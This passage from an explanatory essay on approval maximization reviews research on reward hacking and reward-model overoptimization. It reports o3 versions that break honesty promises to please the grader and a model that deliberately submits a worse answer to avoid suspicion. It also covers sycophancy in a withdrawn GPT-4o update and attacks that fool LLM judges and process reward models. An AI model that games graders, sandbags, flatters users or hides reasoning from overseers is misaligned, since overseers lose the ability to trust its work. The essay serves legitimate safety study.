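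Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new language model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the task-specific reward model.

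In a reply included in a version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that hiding the text from the reward model mimics people who have no time to check a long article. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment as a study of weak supervision, but in making it they concede that the result may depend on the supervision being weak.

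The rerun fits the condition on premise 2, that a maximizer picks a misleading action only if it outscores the best honest one. A model that can't work out the right answer has no good honest option, and a reward model that can't check answers can't reward it for finding one. The model can then raise its score only by being more persuasive. Once both models had the full text, answering correctly became a good way to score well.

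The programming result is harder to explain away. The training setup also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws caused most of the effect.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports a newer, much smaller human study that doesn't compare models before and after training. Ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged from the text alone whether an AI system had actually followed its instructions. They agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The majority didn't recognize any of the 15 compliant responses as compliant. People clearly find this task hard, but the volunteers erred by failing to credit honest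 work, which isn't the error an approval maximizer would exploit.

### Blind selection and deliberate search

Christiano says that an approval maximizer "actively seeks" errors, a phrase that could describe either blind selection or deliberate search. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor high scores whatever the reason for them, so both can select blindly, favoring an error even if nobody has noticed it and nothing in the system represents it as one. In a deliberate search, the agent uses a model of its grader to work out what the grader would wrongly accept, and acts on that.

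An agent that searches deliberately can find errors that blind selection almost never would. Suppose an exploit takes ten particular steps in a row, and the base policy takes each step one time in ten. A random attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries, so best-of-1,000 finds the exploit only about once in ten million runs. An agent that understands the grader could plan all ten steps and carry them out on its first attempt. Blind training can also find the exploit if each step already raises the score a little, because it can reinforce the steps one by one.

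Blind selection is enough for mispredictions and simple illusions like the robot hand, but an elaborate attack on the rating process seems much more likely to come from an agent that understands that process.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to distinguish reward-seeking models from those that have merely picked up habits that earn reward, a distinction they credit to Turner. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior.

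To test whether a model is guided by beliefs about the grader or is only following a habit, researchers train two copies of it on invented documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards. The copies should behave differently if such beliefs guide them, and alike otherwise.

They applied the test to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse.

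| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. It also favored the grader more than early versions did across 14 coding evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied. Reinforcement learning has no foresight, but here it seems to have produced a model that considers what its grader wants. One likely reason is that working this out increases reward in many tasks.

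These were unfinished models with artificially implanted beliefs, so the percentages do not tell us how often a released model would break a promise.

### Thinking about the grader without looking for its errors

An agent can think about how its work will be graded without trying to exploit anything. Suppose the coding assistant expects a hidden test with an empty list as input, so it makes sure its program handles empty lists. The user gets a better program. If the assistant leaves a bug in place because it expects no test to catch the bug, it is exploiting a gap in the tests. Its thinking about tests may look much the same in both cases, so the distinction depends on what the agent does when a high score and good work require different things.

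Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes outside the scenario the model is in. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, they report that such reasoning increased during part of the capabilities training of o3 and newer models. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* criticizes their reading of the transcripts. They reply that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same stretch of training. They also say that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm," though a model has to do it before it can get around monitoring.

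Other cases are clearly adversarial. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." They also show a transcript in which a user asks a late version of o3 for an odd number, but attached data show that the grader rewards even ones. The model openly disregards the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. They picked this transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how common such behavior is.

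Researchers can also create this tendency on purpose. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it does so, so that people who audit AI systems can practice on it. This shows that a language model can learn to exploit its grader deliberately, but not that ordinary training would teach it to.

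### How easily errors turn up in current graders

All of this depends on graders having errors that a search can find. Researchers have tested directly for such errors in ordinary reward models, process reward models (which score each step of reasoning), and language models that developers use as judges.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write responses that get high scores from a reward model despite being poor and unlike its training data. The policy reliably found such responses even for Nemotron 340B, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding these responses to a reward model's training data made the model more robust.

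Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, examined three process reward models for mathematics. They used an automated search to find a string of 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions, then added it to flawed solutions to new problems. In a separate experiment, they used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small language model to score well on two of the reward models.

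| Process reward model | Score of flawed solutions | Score with the string added | Score after ordinary training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.92 | above 0.8 | 4% at best |
| Skywork 7B | 0.32 | 0.38 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

The string worked against the smallest model, had little effect on the larger Skywork model and slightly backfired on Qwen, though these averages cover only eight solutions per model. Qwen resisted this targeted attack but failed completely under ordinary training. Within 100 training steps, the language model had stopped doing mathematics and only announced that it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, and a response that makes no mathematical claims has none. Resistance to one way of searching for errors is therefore weak evidence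 of resistance to another.

With the Skywork model, the language model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Its average score on new problems rose from 0.25 to 0.64 during training. To find out how much of this gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing their mathematical content, and the average fell to 0.47. They attribute the lost 43% of the gain to style. The rest can hardly reflect better mathematics either, because the language model solved so few problems.

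The experiment has a limitation that recalls the dispute over Wen and colleagues' study. The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems, which came from a difficult mathematics competition. It could rarely succeed through honest work, so the result may be weaker evidence about models that can do the task.

Some errors in language-model judges are easy to find. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted responses consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. Specialized reward models did better but still made such errors, while versions retrained to resist these responses accepted almost none. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews tests of 15 attacks and 7 defenses on 12 models and concludes that judges are broadly vulnerable. Rewording the judge's instructions could change its robustness by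 up to 40 percentage points.

People designed most of these attacks on judges to find errors, so the attacks are evidence that the errors exist but not that ordinary training would find them. An error that many judges share is more worrying because a developer can't remove it by switching judges. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks transferred between openly available judges 50–63% of the time. Attacks succeeded less often against committees of different models (39% of the time with three models and 19% with seven), probably because the models make different mistakes.

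A committee doesn't help with mistakes that all its members make. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked AI models to tell sound machine learning experiments from versions with a deliberately inserted flaw. The three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7) all failed on 290 of the 1,858 items. Some of those items may have been faulty, but human reviewers checked 79 items that all three models had missed and judged 52 of them valid, so all three still missed many real flaws.

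Errors like these also make it hard to measure how well a search has worked. Researchers who try to make language models produce harmful content often use a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that a new attack may get a higher success rate simply because it is better at exploiting the judge.

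## Reward-model overoptimization as evidence

To see when a search is exploiting its judge, researchers need a second score that the search does not use. The search optimizes a proxy score, and researchers use a more trusted gold score only to check the result. Overoptimization begins when further optimization still raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score.

Ideally the gold score would come from people, but measuring small differences reliably takes many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. The experiment is directly relevant to the choice between the two agents because each of its curves starts at a policy trained to imitate people and follows that policy as optimization turns it into an approval maximizer.

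### A reward model in the human's place

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human comparisons, as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels, just as reward models are normally trained to predict people's preferences.

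The base policy was usually a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations of following instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy model, using best-of-n in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. They set the base policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a policy with a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation better than the imitator it started from.

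They print the answers that best-of-n selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy model with 12 million parameters:

| Candidates | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
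| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten candidates, the search finds the right answer, but with a hundred it finds a wrong answer that the proxy model scores much higher. The table also shows that the gold model is fallible, since it scores the pothole higher than the sponge.

Averaging over many prompts removes the jumps and leaves a regular pattern. The gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

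### How far best-of-n moves a policy

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the base policy. For best-of-n, this divergence depends only on n.

Rank all the responses the base policy could give by their proxy scores, and let u be the fraction of responses that score below a given one. A response drawn at random is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning as for the largest of n errors, best-of-n makes a response at u exactly n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the base policy does. The KL divergence is the winner's average value of the logarithm of this ratio:

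KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u for the winner)

That average is ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du = −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10, this is 2.303 − 0.9, or about 1.40 nats. The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same score. If some scores tie, as when many responses amount to the same action, the formula gives an upper limit. For the coding assistant with its four possible actions, best-of-1,000 moves the policy by about 3.8 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

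Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves like a distance. The table shows another reason d is convenient. The table's last column gives the average gain, in standard deviations, if quality is normally distributed and the proxy is perfect.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain with a perfect proxy |
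|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 |

The gain is about 1.3 times d in every row, so a perfect proxy would produce a nearly straight line. The curve for a real proxy bends below it.

### The two fitted laws

If R is the average gold score, the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n;
- R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

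Here α measures how much each unit of distance improves the gold score, and β measures how quickly this benefit shrinks as distance grows. Both depend on the proxy model and its training data, and their values differ between the two methods. The second formula can't be right very close to zero distance, because its slope becomes infinite there, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

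They found both formulas by trial and error, which is normally a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β), and returns to the imitator's level at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidates, and the policy there is one standard deviation better than the imitator. The curve returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million candidates. A developer who picks an n somewhat above the peak therefore loses part of the benefit but still does better than imitation on this measure.

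The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. This margin is wider than that of best-of-n in KL terms, but reinforcement learning also increases KL divergence much faster. In best-of-n, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

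"Direct alignment" methods, which train the policy itself on human comparisons without a separate reward model, produce a related curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

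### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy models led to better gold scores and less overoptimization. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the proxy models grew.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxy models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a prediction loss of 0.693 (lower is better). New comparisons helped much more than repeated ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

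Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxy models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n.

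That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the theoretical model, this happens because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore use the data only to pick the best of those 2M, and the best of many normally distributed values improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

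For the smallest proxy model, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. The plain logarithm fit almost equally well, explaining 99.0%, while the raw number of comparisons explained only 57%. Under either logarithmic fit, extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

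The same analysis implies that the safe amount of optimization, measured in nats, also grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

The effect of the policy's size is less clear. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy model sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by current standards.

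### When the gold score rises, falls or does both

Independent, normally distributed errors make the gold score rise more slowly but do not make it fall. In the earlier example, where half of every score was error, the gain is about 0.93 times d instead of 1.3 times d, so such noise lowers α and leaves β at zero.

Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the model learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the finding that β shrinks as proxy models become larger and presumably more robust.

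Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four shapes the curve can take: true quality may improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. The earlier example in which even best-of-2 did worse than plain sampling is a case of decline from the start.

Their analysis shows when adding candidates helps in best-of-n. It raises average quality if, among the responses that win at the current n, those with higher proxy scores tend to be better, and lowers it if they tend to be worse. More exactly, the direction depends on the covariance between quality and ln u among the winners. As n grows, the winners have higher proxy scores, so if the proxy ranks ordinary responses well but extreme ones badly, average quality rises and then falls.

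Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that there is never more than one turning point, whatever the true reward, provided it is bounded and not negative. That is too general, as a small example with invented numbers shows. List four responses from the lowest proxy score to the highest:

| Share of the base policy's responses | True quality |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 49% | 8 |
| 0.99% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 10 |

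Average quality is 6.4 with one candidate, 7.6 with five, 1.6 with 300 and almost 10 with 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That seems plausible for averages over many prompts, where Gao and colleagues saw a single peak. But a developer can't be certain that quality will keep falling once it has started to fall, or that it won't drop later if it is still rising.

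### Rubrics and a stricter judge

Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to each prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for overoptimization in this newer form of training. They trained language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered satisfied.

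Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on a separate benchmark and had two judges grade the same answers. GPT-4o mini supplied the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different developer, supplied the gold score. Claude costs about 20 times as much, so training against it throughout would be expensive.

On the medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Meanwhile the proxy score kept climbing, to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. Other runs followed the same pattern, with larger declines in science:

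| Model size | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

On the training questions, the 8-billion-parameter model still earned 98% of the possible reward in medicine and 95% in science during those last 200 steps, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have seen nothing wrong.

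Because the two judges are different models, one might be stricter than the other. Yang and colleagues answer that a fixed difference in strictness would shift one curve by a constant, so it could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. They acknowledge that the gold judge's errors might change as the policy's style changes, which this reasoning doesn't rule out. But the policy's answers also became more uniform and template-like late in training, as one would expect if it had found easy ways to satisfy criteria that recur across many prompts.

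### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Experiments with simulated robots can do without a second judge, because the simulator records what actually happened. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They started with a policy from supervised training and used reinforcement learning to optimize it against Robometer, a reward model that judges success from camera images. For comparison, they trained other copies of the policy on the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task.

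| | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on the simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer training made the robot more successful but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. A second reward model had the same effect. When the researchers transferred the policies to a real robot arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

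The usual curve would not reveal this problem, because the natural gold score is the success rate, which went up. Testing the reward model's accuracy would not reveal it either. Robometer scored a random success by the starting policy above a random failure by the same policy 85% of the time, because most failures were clumsy attempts that made no progress. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

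Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy under a penalty for diverging from the starting policy. The formula multiplies each action's original probability by an exponential function of its score. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even if successes score higher still.

Suppose the robot opens the right drawer 17% of the time, opens the wrong one 14% of the time and fails in some other way 69% of the time. If optimization doubles the weight of the first two outcomes, the new frequencies are 26%, 21% and 53%. The robot now opens both the right and the wrong drawer more often and has fewer clumsy failures.

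In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, with a decoy next to it. Before training, the researchers also used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the decoy more often. Training raised the rate from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

This is stronger evidence about the choice between imitation and approval than a falling average from another reward model. The simulator's record shows that optimization made a specific wrong action more frequent than it was before reward training, and the comparison with the simulator's reward shows that the reward model was responsible. But the starting policy was poor and already opened the wrong drawer often, so reinforcement learning amplified an existing mistake rather than producing a new one.

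### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case from a deployed product concerns sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

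Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly contradicted the company's published specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. So OpenAI had stated what it wanted and still released a model that did something else.

It is less certain that overoptimization caused this. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation fits the pattern well. If people liked the flattering answers when they rated them, a reward model could have predicted their ratings correctly. The error would then lie in what the ratings measured, and a more accurate reward model would have made no difference.

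But a model's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and Fortune reported that the differences between them could have contributed to the behavior. OpenAI said it would refine both its training techniques and its system prompts.

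Unlike the experiments, the incident offers no comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without the suspected feedback, and no gold score measured during training. Given OpenAI's explanation, overoptimization of users' approval was probably part of the cause, but the incident isn't enough to establish how large a part. It does show that this kind of error can get past a major developer's checks and reach a very large number of people.

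### What the start of the curve shows about imitation

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the point d = 0 is a policy trained on human demonstrations, and every point to its right is the same policy after some optimization for predicted approval. The comparison is unusually clean because the prompts, base policy and scoring method are the same for both agents.

Some later experiments start further from pure imitation. Aouad and colleagues, for example, sampled from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions.

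The curves show that imitation is rarely the best policy for ordinary tasks. In nearly all these experiments, moderate optimization raises the gold score before further optimization lowers it. The benefit can be large. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that a model's summaries of forum posts had a win rate of 42% after supervised training, and that standard reinforcement learning methods raised this to about 75%.

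A defender of imitation can accept this, because the argument concerns what happens when a system searches hard. The curves also support that argument, since they show that searching for a high predicted rating tends to find the model's errors, and that these errors can become large enough to outweigh the real improvement. But the harm grows gradually, at least on average, so a developer with a trustworthy gold score could stop near the peak and keep most of the benefit.

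Stopping optimization at the right moment requires a gold score, but people usually use a reward model because trustworthy judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues had a gold score for every response only because they treated another model's scores as the truth.

### How much a gold score can miss

A model used as the gold standard has its own errors. Comparing its scores with the proxy's does not reveal errors that the two share, because both scores rise when the policy exploits them. This risk is considerable in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the proxy models learned from the gold model's labels and had the same architecture. If the gold model scored confident answers too highly, a good proxy would learn to do the same.

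Their measurements leave out any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want, which they name as the main limitation. The curves may therefore understate how much damage optimization does from a human point of view. They could also overstate it, because the gold model too has to judge unusual responses and might underrate some that people would like. The robot experiment avoids both possibilities by measuring the outcome directly, but only for a simple task whose correct result the researchers could define in advance.

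The errors that policies exploit are also mostly mundane. Wang and colleagues describe exploiting surface features, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user, as the most common form of reward hacking. Huang and colleagues likewise list length, markdown formatting and emojis among the usual targets.

In one comparison, a standard reinforcement learning method made a chat model's answers 36% longer and raised its win rate by 9.8 points. After a correction for length, most of that gain remained (7.2 points), and the downside for users was some extra reading. Length doesn't fully explain overoptimization, though. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the gold score from falling, and may have made the problem worse.

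These results strongly support premise 2, that maximizing predicted approval finds errors, and much more weakly support premise 3, that what it finds is harmful. Validating an angry user's impulsive plan can do harm, and so could bad medical advice that satisfies a rubric. But a lower average score usually means a longer or less accurate answer, which is far less harmful than an action that threatens many people.

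An average would be a poor way to detect such an action in any case. Suppose one response in a thousand were disastrous, and the gold model scored it ten standard deviations below normal. The average gold score would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. The average could therefore keep rising while the policy became dangerous, much as the robot's success rate rose while it opened the wrong drawer more often. The average could also fall steeply without any response being dangerous.

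The experiments also compare the two agents only where imitation is comparatively easy. Gao and colleagues used prompts similar in kind to those in the demonstrations, so the base policy had been trained on examples of people handling similar requests. Its score at d = 0 is weak evidence of how an imitator behaves when no human example resembles its situation.

The fitted laws describe optimization without deliberate manipulation of the proxy. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were not powerful enough for such manipulation, and that the laws might break down once models were. The later tests of o3, in which an unfinished model acted on its beliefs about the grader, suggest that this limitation has become more serious. An agent that works out what its grader will accept might suddenly find a damaging exploit, without the gradual decline that would warn a developer to stop.

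## Whether approval maximization can be made safe

To guard against sudden exploits, a developer needs ratings that are hard to exploit, or an agent that doesn't try to exploit them. Christiano hoped for some of both. His Arbital essay *In defense of maximization* warns about manipulative arguments and compromised computers, but it also gives four reasons why the danger did not seem decisive to him.

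### Rating actions instead of outcomes

In Christiano's scheme, the overseer rates actions, not their consequences. Suppose the coding assistant earned its score whenever all the tests passed. Deleting the tests would achieve that, as would many other tricks that nobody thought to forbid. An overseer who rated the proposed command instead would give "delete the tests" a low rating, because he can see what is wrong with it. Christiano thought this left only deliberate misunderstandings, attacks on the overseer and similar tricks, which seemed much easier to handle than every possible way of producing an outcome.

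Rating each action separately also gives the agent less reason to interfere with later ratings. *Approval directed agents* describes a version of Arthur that learns from ratings Hugh enters after Arthur acts. Even if Arthur works out that its score is whatever Hugh types, it has no reason to act today so that Hugh types higher numbers tomorrow, because it picks each action for that action's own rating. Rating actions separately doesn't protect against an action that changes its own rating, such as the file that alters its recorded score when someone opens it.

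The same essay predicts that approval-directed agents will fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do mediocre work instead of pursuing a distorted goal, and somebody will soon notice. The experiments by Wen and colleagues support only part of this prediction. Training under weak supervision produced mediocre work, but it also made the mistakes harder to notice.

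### Help from other AI systems

Christiano suggests that the overseer consult AI systems about as capable as the agent, which could point out misunderstandings, raise the strongest objections to an action and correct errors in the overseer's reasoning. The overseer could also have two agents make rival proposals and argue about them in front of him.

Help of this kind is meant to catch actions that fool the overseer, such as the patch that fails only on inputs he won't try. A rival agent could win the argument by supplying such an input, and the overseer would only have to run the program to see it fail. Bad strategic advice is harder to expose, because nobody can demonstrate the flaw so simply and the overseer has to decide which of two persuasive agents to believe.

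The agent may also learn to exploit the helpers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR AI, points out that this is more likely when a helper directly provides the signal that the main system is trained to optimize. Christiano's helpers influence the rating, so much the same risk applies to them. A helper is safer if the main system's goal depends little on the helper's output. For example, a developer could use a helper's verdict only to decide whether to release a system, but then the helper wouldn't improve the ratings used in training.

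Christiano also suggests having slightly weaker AI systems look for problems in the rating process before the overseer evaluates an action. He thinks this is especially important for flaws that a developer can't repair afterwards, because the first exploit would permanently compromise the process. For example, a weaker system could try to write a file that changes its own rating, and the developer could then secure the software before a stronger agent submits anything.

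The weaker system must find every serious flaw, because the agent can exploit any one it misses. If there are ten flaws and the weaker system has a 90% chance of finding each, it finds all ten only 35% of the time. The flaws it misses are also likely to be those that take more skill to find, which makes the stronger agent better placed to find them. Even a thorough search can miss a simple flaw, as Tiwari and colleagues found with Qwen's process reward model.

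### Approval for the agent's own reasoning

Christiano's most ambitious idea is to apply approval to the agent's internal steps. The agent would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly, not because it helps the agent get a high rating in the end. Hugh wouldn't approve of searching for ways to fool him, so the agent wouldn't do it, no matter how highly the resulting action might score.

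The agent can't seek approval for every step, because working out whether Hugh would approve of a step takes further steps. If each of those also needed approval, the agent could never begin. Christiano answered that the process can end in simple routines that follow fixed rules, much as a processor moves data because that is the next instruction. Routines weaker than the overseer might still exploit errors, but he considered that a much smaller and more familiar problem.

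Christiano thought the biggest question was whether developers could organize an AI system's internal behavior this way. Current language models fit the idea poorly because developers adjust a network until its outputs score well, and don't choose its internal steps. *Approval directed agents* warns that searching for agents by judging only their behavior gives the developer very little control over what happens inside them. Christiano thought people were unlikely to build whole intelligent systems through such a search, but he expected them to build components that way. Developers can rate the reasoning that a language model writes down, but a model can learn to hide information in innocent-looking text, as an experiment with loan applications, described below, shows.

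Christiano knew of no credible scenario in which maximizing approval was especially dangerous, but he said he would feel more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this discomfort is a sign of a basic mistake in the design. His criticism applies to any agent that is motivated to get high outputs from a grader. The grader can be a person, a learned model or a hypothetical judge, such as Albert Einstein rating a plan after thinking about it. Inputs that fool the grader can get the highest grades, so such an agent is searching for them by design.

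He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well, and can choose what her son will care about. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while "value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first both children do what she wants. Then evaluation-child gets to know her better. She has a crush on his gym teacher, and his model of her rates plans slightly higher when they keep him near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became vastly more intelligent than she is, he might find that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard makes the model return a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child would have no reason to write the symbols, because doing so isn't hard work.

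Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. One reader imagined him learning that brain surgery might make him more hardworking and asking a friend to operate, with fatal results. Turner agreed that value-child could overrate a plan in this way. But value-child would want to know about the error, whereas evaluation-child would want to exploit it.

The argument concerns what an agent wants, not how developers train it. Training on approval might produce an agent that doesn't care about ratings, just as praise might teach a child to enjoy hard work without making him care about praise. But the tests of o3 by Højmark and colleagues suggest that training on approval can also produce an agent that does care about them.

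Turner personally estimated a probability of about 95% that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the agent. He granted that checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but said this no longer holds when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to exploit it. He therefore saw little hope in making the agent and the grader more capable together.

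### Few actions or many

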